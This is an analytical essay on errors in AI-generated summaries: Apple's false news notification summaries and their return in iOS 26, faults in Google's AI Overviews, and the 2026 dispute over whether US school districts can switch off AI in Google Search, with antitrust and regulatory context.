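Apple withdrew a whole category of its notification summaries, which combine several notifications from the same app into one generated sentence. The feature launched in October 2024, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. In December, some readers received a summary of BBC alerts with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) described another false summary, in which a New York Times headline about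 an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested".

The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this was not enough, and a Washington Post columnist reported another false summary. In mid-January, Apple turned the summaries off for all news and entertainment apps.

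Apple stopped summarising news altogether, so a differently worded headline could not trigger a summary. The withdrawal also removed every accurate summary, but readers lost little because they still received the original alerts. People would lose more if Google withdrew overviews for all health questions, especially the overviews that tell them to get urgent care.

The summaries returned in July 2025 in a test version of Apple's iOS 26. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), users could choose which categories of app had summaries, news summaries appeared in italics with a notice that Apple Intelligence had written them, and users could report a concern directly. People turning on news summaries also saw a warning in red that a summary might change the meaning of a headline, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple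 Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*.

Apple said it had improved the summaries, but the press reports of their return give no error rate. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* asked whether they were any better and showed some confusing new ones. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, had said the feature should not return until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No trial could show zero risk, because by the rule of three, even 30,000 summaries in a row without a false headline would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

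The BBC describes Apple's original summaries as optional, so letting people refuse them did not prevent the false headlines or keep the BBC's logo from appearing beside text it had not written. Clear labels help with this misattribution, and Apple added them when it restored the feature. Google's labelling has been less consistent. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the words "AI Overview" were missing from some overviews on computers but not on phones.

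### Who found the faults, and how quickly companies acted

Outsiders publicly reported all of these faults:

| Fault | Who reported it | How soon the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about glue and rocks, May 2024 | Users on social media | Within days for some answers, with broader fixes by the end of the month |
| The glue advice again, June 2024 | The Verge | Reporters found no overview by June 12 |
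| False news alerts, December 2024 | The BBC and others | About a month |
| Liver test ranges, January 2026 | The Guardian | Within nine days for two queries |
| Reworded liver queries, January 2026 | The Guardian | Apparently within hours |

The table doesn't show what share of faults companies find themselves, because faults that Google catches before release don't make the news. The hidden overviews that Hu and colleagues found suggest that Google's checks do stop some bad answers. Apple may have had more trouble finding its own errors. If, as Willison understood, the summaries came from a small model running on each phone, Apple would not necessarily have had copies to check.

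The companies usually acted quickly once a fault was in the news, which partly supports the case for showing answers by default. But the table measures response times from a complaint or public report, and people may have been reading the faulty answer for months before that. Nobody outside Google knows how long the liver overviews had been up or how many people had read them.

Other complaints have taken longer. In the Munich case, a similar false overview still appeared eight days after the publishers' lawyer complained. A patient who presses the thumbs-down button doesn't have a lawyer or a newspaper's readership, and Google does not seem to have published how long it takes to act on such reports.

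A rollback also does nothing for people who have already read the answer. Carmakers write to owners when they recall a faulty model, but Google's statement to Gizmodo about the liver overviews did not mention telling anyone who had seen them. Google could show a correction to signed-in users who had kept their search history. Without one, a patient who had compared their results with the wrong range and decided not to go back to the doctor might never learn that Google had taken the answer down.

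## Who should hold the switch: users, schools, companies or regulators

Google alone decided which searches to block when it took down the liver answers. In the autumn of 2026, American school districts tried to make this kind of decision themselves. They have a strong claim to it, since a school is responsible for what its pupils see in class, but they find Google hard to refuse. Google's Chromebooks are the most widely used student laptops, and pupils do much of their work in its other products, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

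### August: a new tab under an old permission

The dispute began in Google Classroom, the software many schools use to set and collect work. On August 10, Google started adding a tab for its Gemini chatbot to the Classroom pages of pupils of all ages. Pupils could use it to turn their teachers' materials into flashcards and practice quizzes. Until then, the tab had been on by default only for students aged 18 and over, according to Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*.

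Google (2026) told administrators in a notice on August 4 that the tab was on by default, but that pupils got it only if their school had also given them Gemini or Gemini Notebook, a study tool that works from documents the user supplies. If a school had already turned off Gemini in Classroom for students, it stayed off. Some reports left out these conditions and said only that Google had turned on its chatbot for many schoolchildren. The notice isn't entirely consistent, because its introduction implies that pupils needed access to all three products, while its list of conditions requires at least one of Gemini and Gemini Notebook. Torney's account matches the list.

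Schools that had refused Gemini therefore did not get it. But at schools that had accepted Gemini or Gemini Notebook, the earlier permission now covered a new feature for younger children. Google told Education Week that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. But Torney reports that several administrators told The New York Times they had learned of the change only afterwards. He objects that Google leaves it to schools' IT staff to notice new features. An opt-in becomes weaker when a company keeps adding features to a product that people have already agreed to.

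### From moratoriums to workarounds

In September, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, announced one-year moratoriums on pupils' use of generative AI while officials wrote policies. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's covers every pupil using a school device. Neither district could fully enforce its rule through Google's settings, because no administrator could turn off the AI in Search.

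On November 3, Google reversed its approach to defaults. In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Phillips (2026) announced new controls for Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. All four would be off for kindergarten through high school (K-12) accounts until administrators turned them on. Jodi Carreon, who runs the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, told NPR she was excited when she first read that schools could turn off AI.

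Phillips, a Google vice president, told The New York Times that Search and AI were "deeply integrated" and that pupils in schools that ban AI would see a message from their school that Search was unavailable. Google clarified that afternoon that schools could turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search separately, but that Search would still come with AI Overviews and AI Mode (Rijo, 2026, *Google will cut Search for K-12 students*). Google's announcement gave no starting date, but The New York Times reported that the change would come early in 2027.

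Parents and campaigners raised the issue of overviews at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee on Friday, November 13, and by Monday overviews had disappeared from the district's devices. The district made no formal announcement, and campaigners confirmed the change by asking parents for videos of their children's laptop screens. The district later said it had temporarily suspended overviews to keep pupils' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". ABC News reports that the district probably used another company's software, and that Fairfax County in Virginia built its own browser plug-ins to remove the summaries.

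By early December, Google had still not offered schools a version of Search without AI. Some districts were considering other search engines or dropping Google's products altogether. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) reports that Chicago's district was resisting too and that software companies were competing to sell schools a workaround.

### What a school agrees to when it turns Search on

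Google's plan is opt-in, since pupils get nothing until an administrator acts. But an administrator who turns on Search may want the links and merely put up with the AI. With separate switches, a school would turn on AI answers only if it thought they did more good than harm. If one switch controls both and the school has no other search engine, its agreement shows only that it doesn't think the AI answers are harmful enough to outweigh the value of Search.

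The table uses invented numbers for three schools that all value Search at 10:

| Value the school puts on AI answers | Choice with separate switches | Choice when Search includes AI |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Search with AI, worth 13 | Search with AI, worth 13 |
| −4 | Search alone, worth 10 | Search with AI, worth 6 |
| −12 | Search alone, worth 10 | Neither, worth 0 |

Two of the three schools accept Google's offer, although only one wants the AI. The third keeps AI away from its pupils by giving up Search. Separate switches for Search and AI would serve each school at least as well. So if most American schools turn Search on in 2027, that will be poor evidence that they consider overviews safe for children.

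The second school would no longer choose Google's bundle, which it values at 6, if it could use DuckDuckGo's AI-free version and valued that at 8. The bundle therefore puts less pressure on schools that think well of the alternatives and can switch easily. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, almost all kept Google, though many had never tried Bing.

European data protection law already has a test for bundled consent. Under Article 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation, consent to the use of personal data may not count as freely given if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need the data. The rule covers data rather than what appears on a page, but the same test is useful here. A school that wants Search has to accept generated answers if Search can't work without them. Otherwise, Google is using schools' need for one product to get them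 to accept another.

### Whether Search needs generated answers

Google has said it cannot take AI out of its search products, according to ABC News. This is fair if "AI" includes the machine learning that helps rank ordinary results, but the districts object to overviews and AI Mode. Los Angeles and Fairfax County removed overviews without Google's help. Agarwal and Sen did the same for their participants, who were just as satisfied with Google afterwards. Google also offers its own "Web" filter, and more than half of searches had no overview in July. Google could therefore show schools a results page without overviews.

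A built-in switch would require Google to maintain and test another version of Search. But outside tools are a poor substitute because they can stop working when Google changes the page, and a plug-in that hides an overview may not stop Google from generating it.

Google's better argument is Guided Learning, the step-by-step homework help that it planned to pilot in Search. It announced the same feature for Classroom worldwide on November 3 (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Altavena describes an ordinary overview for "mitochondria", with a diagram and a short list of what these parts of a cell do. A pupil might learn more by working through questions about the diagram than from the overview or a page of links. A school that refused all AI in Search would also lose this kind of help.

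However, Torney reports that pupils using the school version of Gemini could easily switch out of Guided Learning and have the chatbot write whole essays for them. In separate tests, the AI features in Search completed all 180 homework assignments his group gave them. Those tests came before the pilot, so the new version may do better. But schools would be deciding whether to accept Search with AI when there was little published evidence about how well the tutoring works.

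Google also says it wants to give school leaders control over AI in classrooms "as they see fit". The new Gemini default gives them that control, because schools no longer get the chatbot unless they turn it on. The same principle is a reason to provide the separate switch for Search that Google is refusing.

### Why the districts want the decision

Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She argued that a technology company should not be able to override a district's decision to protect its pupils, and that the timing was no coincidence. Google acted about two months after the moratoriums, which is consistent with both her suspicion and Google's explanation that schools had asked for more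 control.

A district can want a separate switch without opposing AI. Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades, told NPR that he wants his high schools to keep up with AI. But he objected to what he called the "AI or nothing" approach and said it may have badly damaged schools' trust in Google.

The districts argue on safety grounds that they are responsible for their pupils and have seen Common Sense Media give these features its lowest rating. If they are wrong about the risk, pupils would miss some useful explanations at school, but a district could reverse its decision once better evidence appeared. Pupils would lose less this way than by losing Search, which is a good reason to let districts refuse the AI while keeping Search.

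A switch held by schools would not protect pupils everywhere. The Los Angeles block covers school devices, so a child can still see overviews on a phone at home, where parents would need their own control. A school switch also works only if someone at the school understands what each setting covers. The school in the North Carolina lawsuit allegedly blocked Gemini but not Search.

### The antitrust theory

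Google may have a legal reason to keep Search and AI together. Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade and left in 2022, told NPR that an off switch for schools would be evidence that the two can be separated. That could undermine Google's recent court victories over publishers.

On September 30, 2026, Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed antitrust suits against Google by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, and Chegg, an online education company. They claimed, among other things, that Google had made them trade their content for search traffic. Mehta answered that the publishers merely expected traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

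The claim that matters for schools was about tying, which is when a company makes customers take a second product to get the first. A tying claim needs two products, and Penske Media (2026) argued in a February brief that it had plausibly alleged them. The court found that the publishers had not shown that there were two products, according to the Japanese trade press (久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*).

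In March, Mehta had dismissed a similar case brought by two small newspaper publishers, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google*. The publishers had meant to argue that Google tied its generated answers to general search, but admitted they had worded the claim badly. Mehta ruled that they lacked standing to bring their search claims, as Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* reports.

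Pizzo describes the autumn ruling as a decision that Search and AI are one integrated product. If the publishers only failed to show that they are separate products, another plaintiff could try again with better evidence, and that evidence might include a switch for schools. This makes her theory more plausible.

There are also reasons to doubt this theory, which is a former employee's guess. Since the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde*, American courts have decided whether something is one product or two mainly by asking whether buyers want the parts separately. School districts are saying publicly that they want Search without AI, and Google can't remove that evidence by refusing them. Google had also refused to give users an off switch since 2024, long before these rulings, though the newspaper publishers' case dates from 2023. The antitrust experts NPR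 consulted were not fully convinced by the theory but did not dismiss it, and Google did not answer NPR's questions about it.

If Pizzo is right, Google is withholding a safety control for a reason unrelated to safety. A regulator could remove that reason by requiring the switch, because a switch provided under a legal order would be weaker evidence of whether Google regards Search and AI as separate products.

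### What the law requires before a default changes

Regulators are badly placed to decide whether a search for "is ferritin of 14 low" should bring up an AI-generated overview. They can more easily require a company to assess a new default before introducing it, or to let people opt out of it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines, including Google, to assess "systemic risks" every year and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. A company that finds such a risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it, which can include changing the design of its service.

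This should cover default-on health answers that millions of people read. It could also cover a change to what triggers an overview, since tripling the number of medicine searches that show one might affect public health more than many new features would. But the Act doesn't define "critical impact", so the company makes the first judgment. The European Commission can disagree and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies have to publish their assessments, but they can wait until three months after receiving an independent audit and can leave out confidential information. Users may therefore see a new default long before they can read how the company assessed it.

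The Act gives users one similar switch by requiring very large services that use recommender systems to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Searchers can use it to refuse personalised recommendations, but an overview can still appear at the top of a results page that isn't personalised.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires search services to do a new risk assessment before any significant change to their design or operation. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the Act can cover generative AI tools that search several websites. The assessments cover illegal content and, for services that children are likely to use, content harmful to children, such as the promotion of suicide or eating disorders. An overview that wrongly reassures an adult about a blood test would normally fall outside both categories. The Act also requires the largest social media services, but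 not search engines, to give adults controls over some legal content. The opt-out that the UK competition regulator required is available to websites but not to people using the search engine.

The United States does not seem to have a general federal rule requiring companies to assess AI answers in search before launch or to provide a switch for them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a company collects personal data from children under 13, but it doesn't give parents control over what a search page shows. A 2022 California law required companies to assess the risks to children before launching new online features. In 2024, a federal appeals court kept that requirement blocked, finding that it probably violated companies' free speech rights because it made them give opinions on how their services might harm children.

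American school districts therefore have to rely mainly on their power as customers. A large district can make a separate switch a condition of its next contract, or threaten to buy other laptops and software. The patient with the ferritin result can also change search engines, but losing one user would put little pressure on Google.
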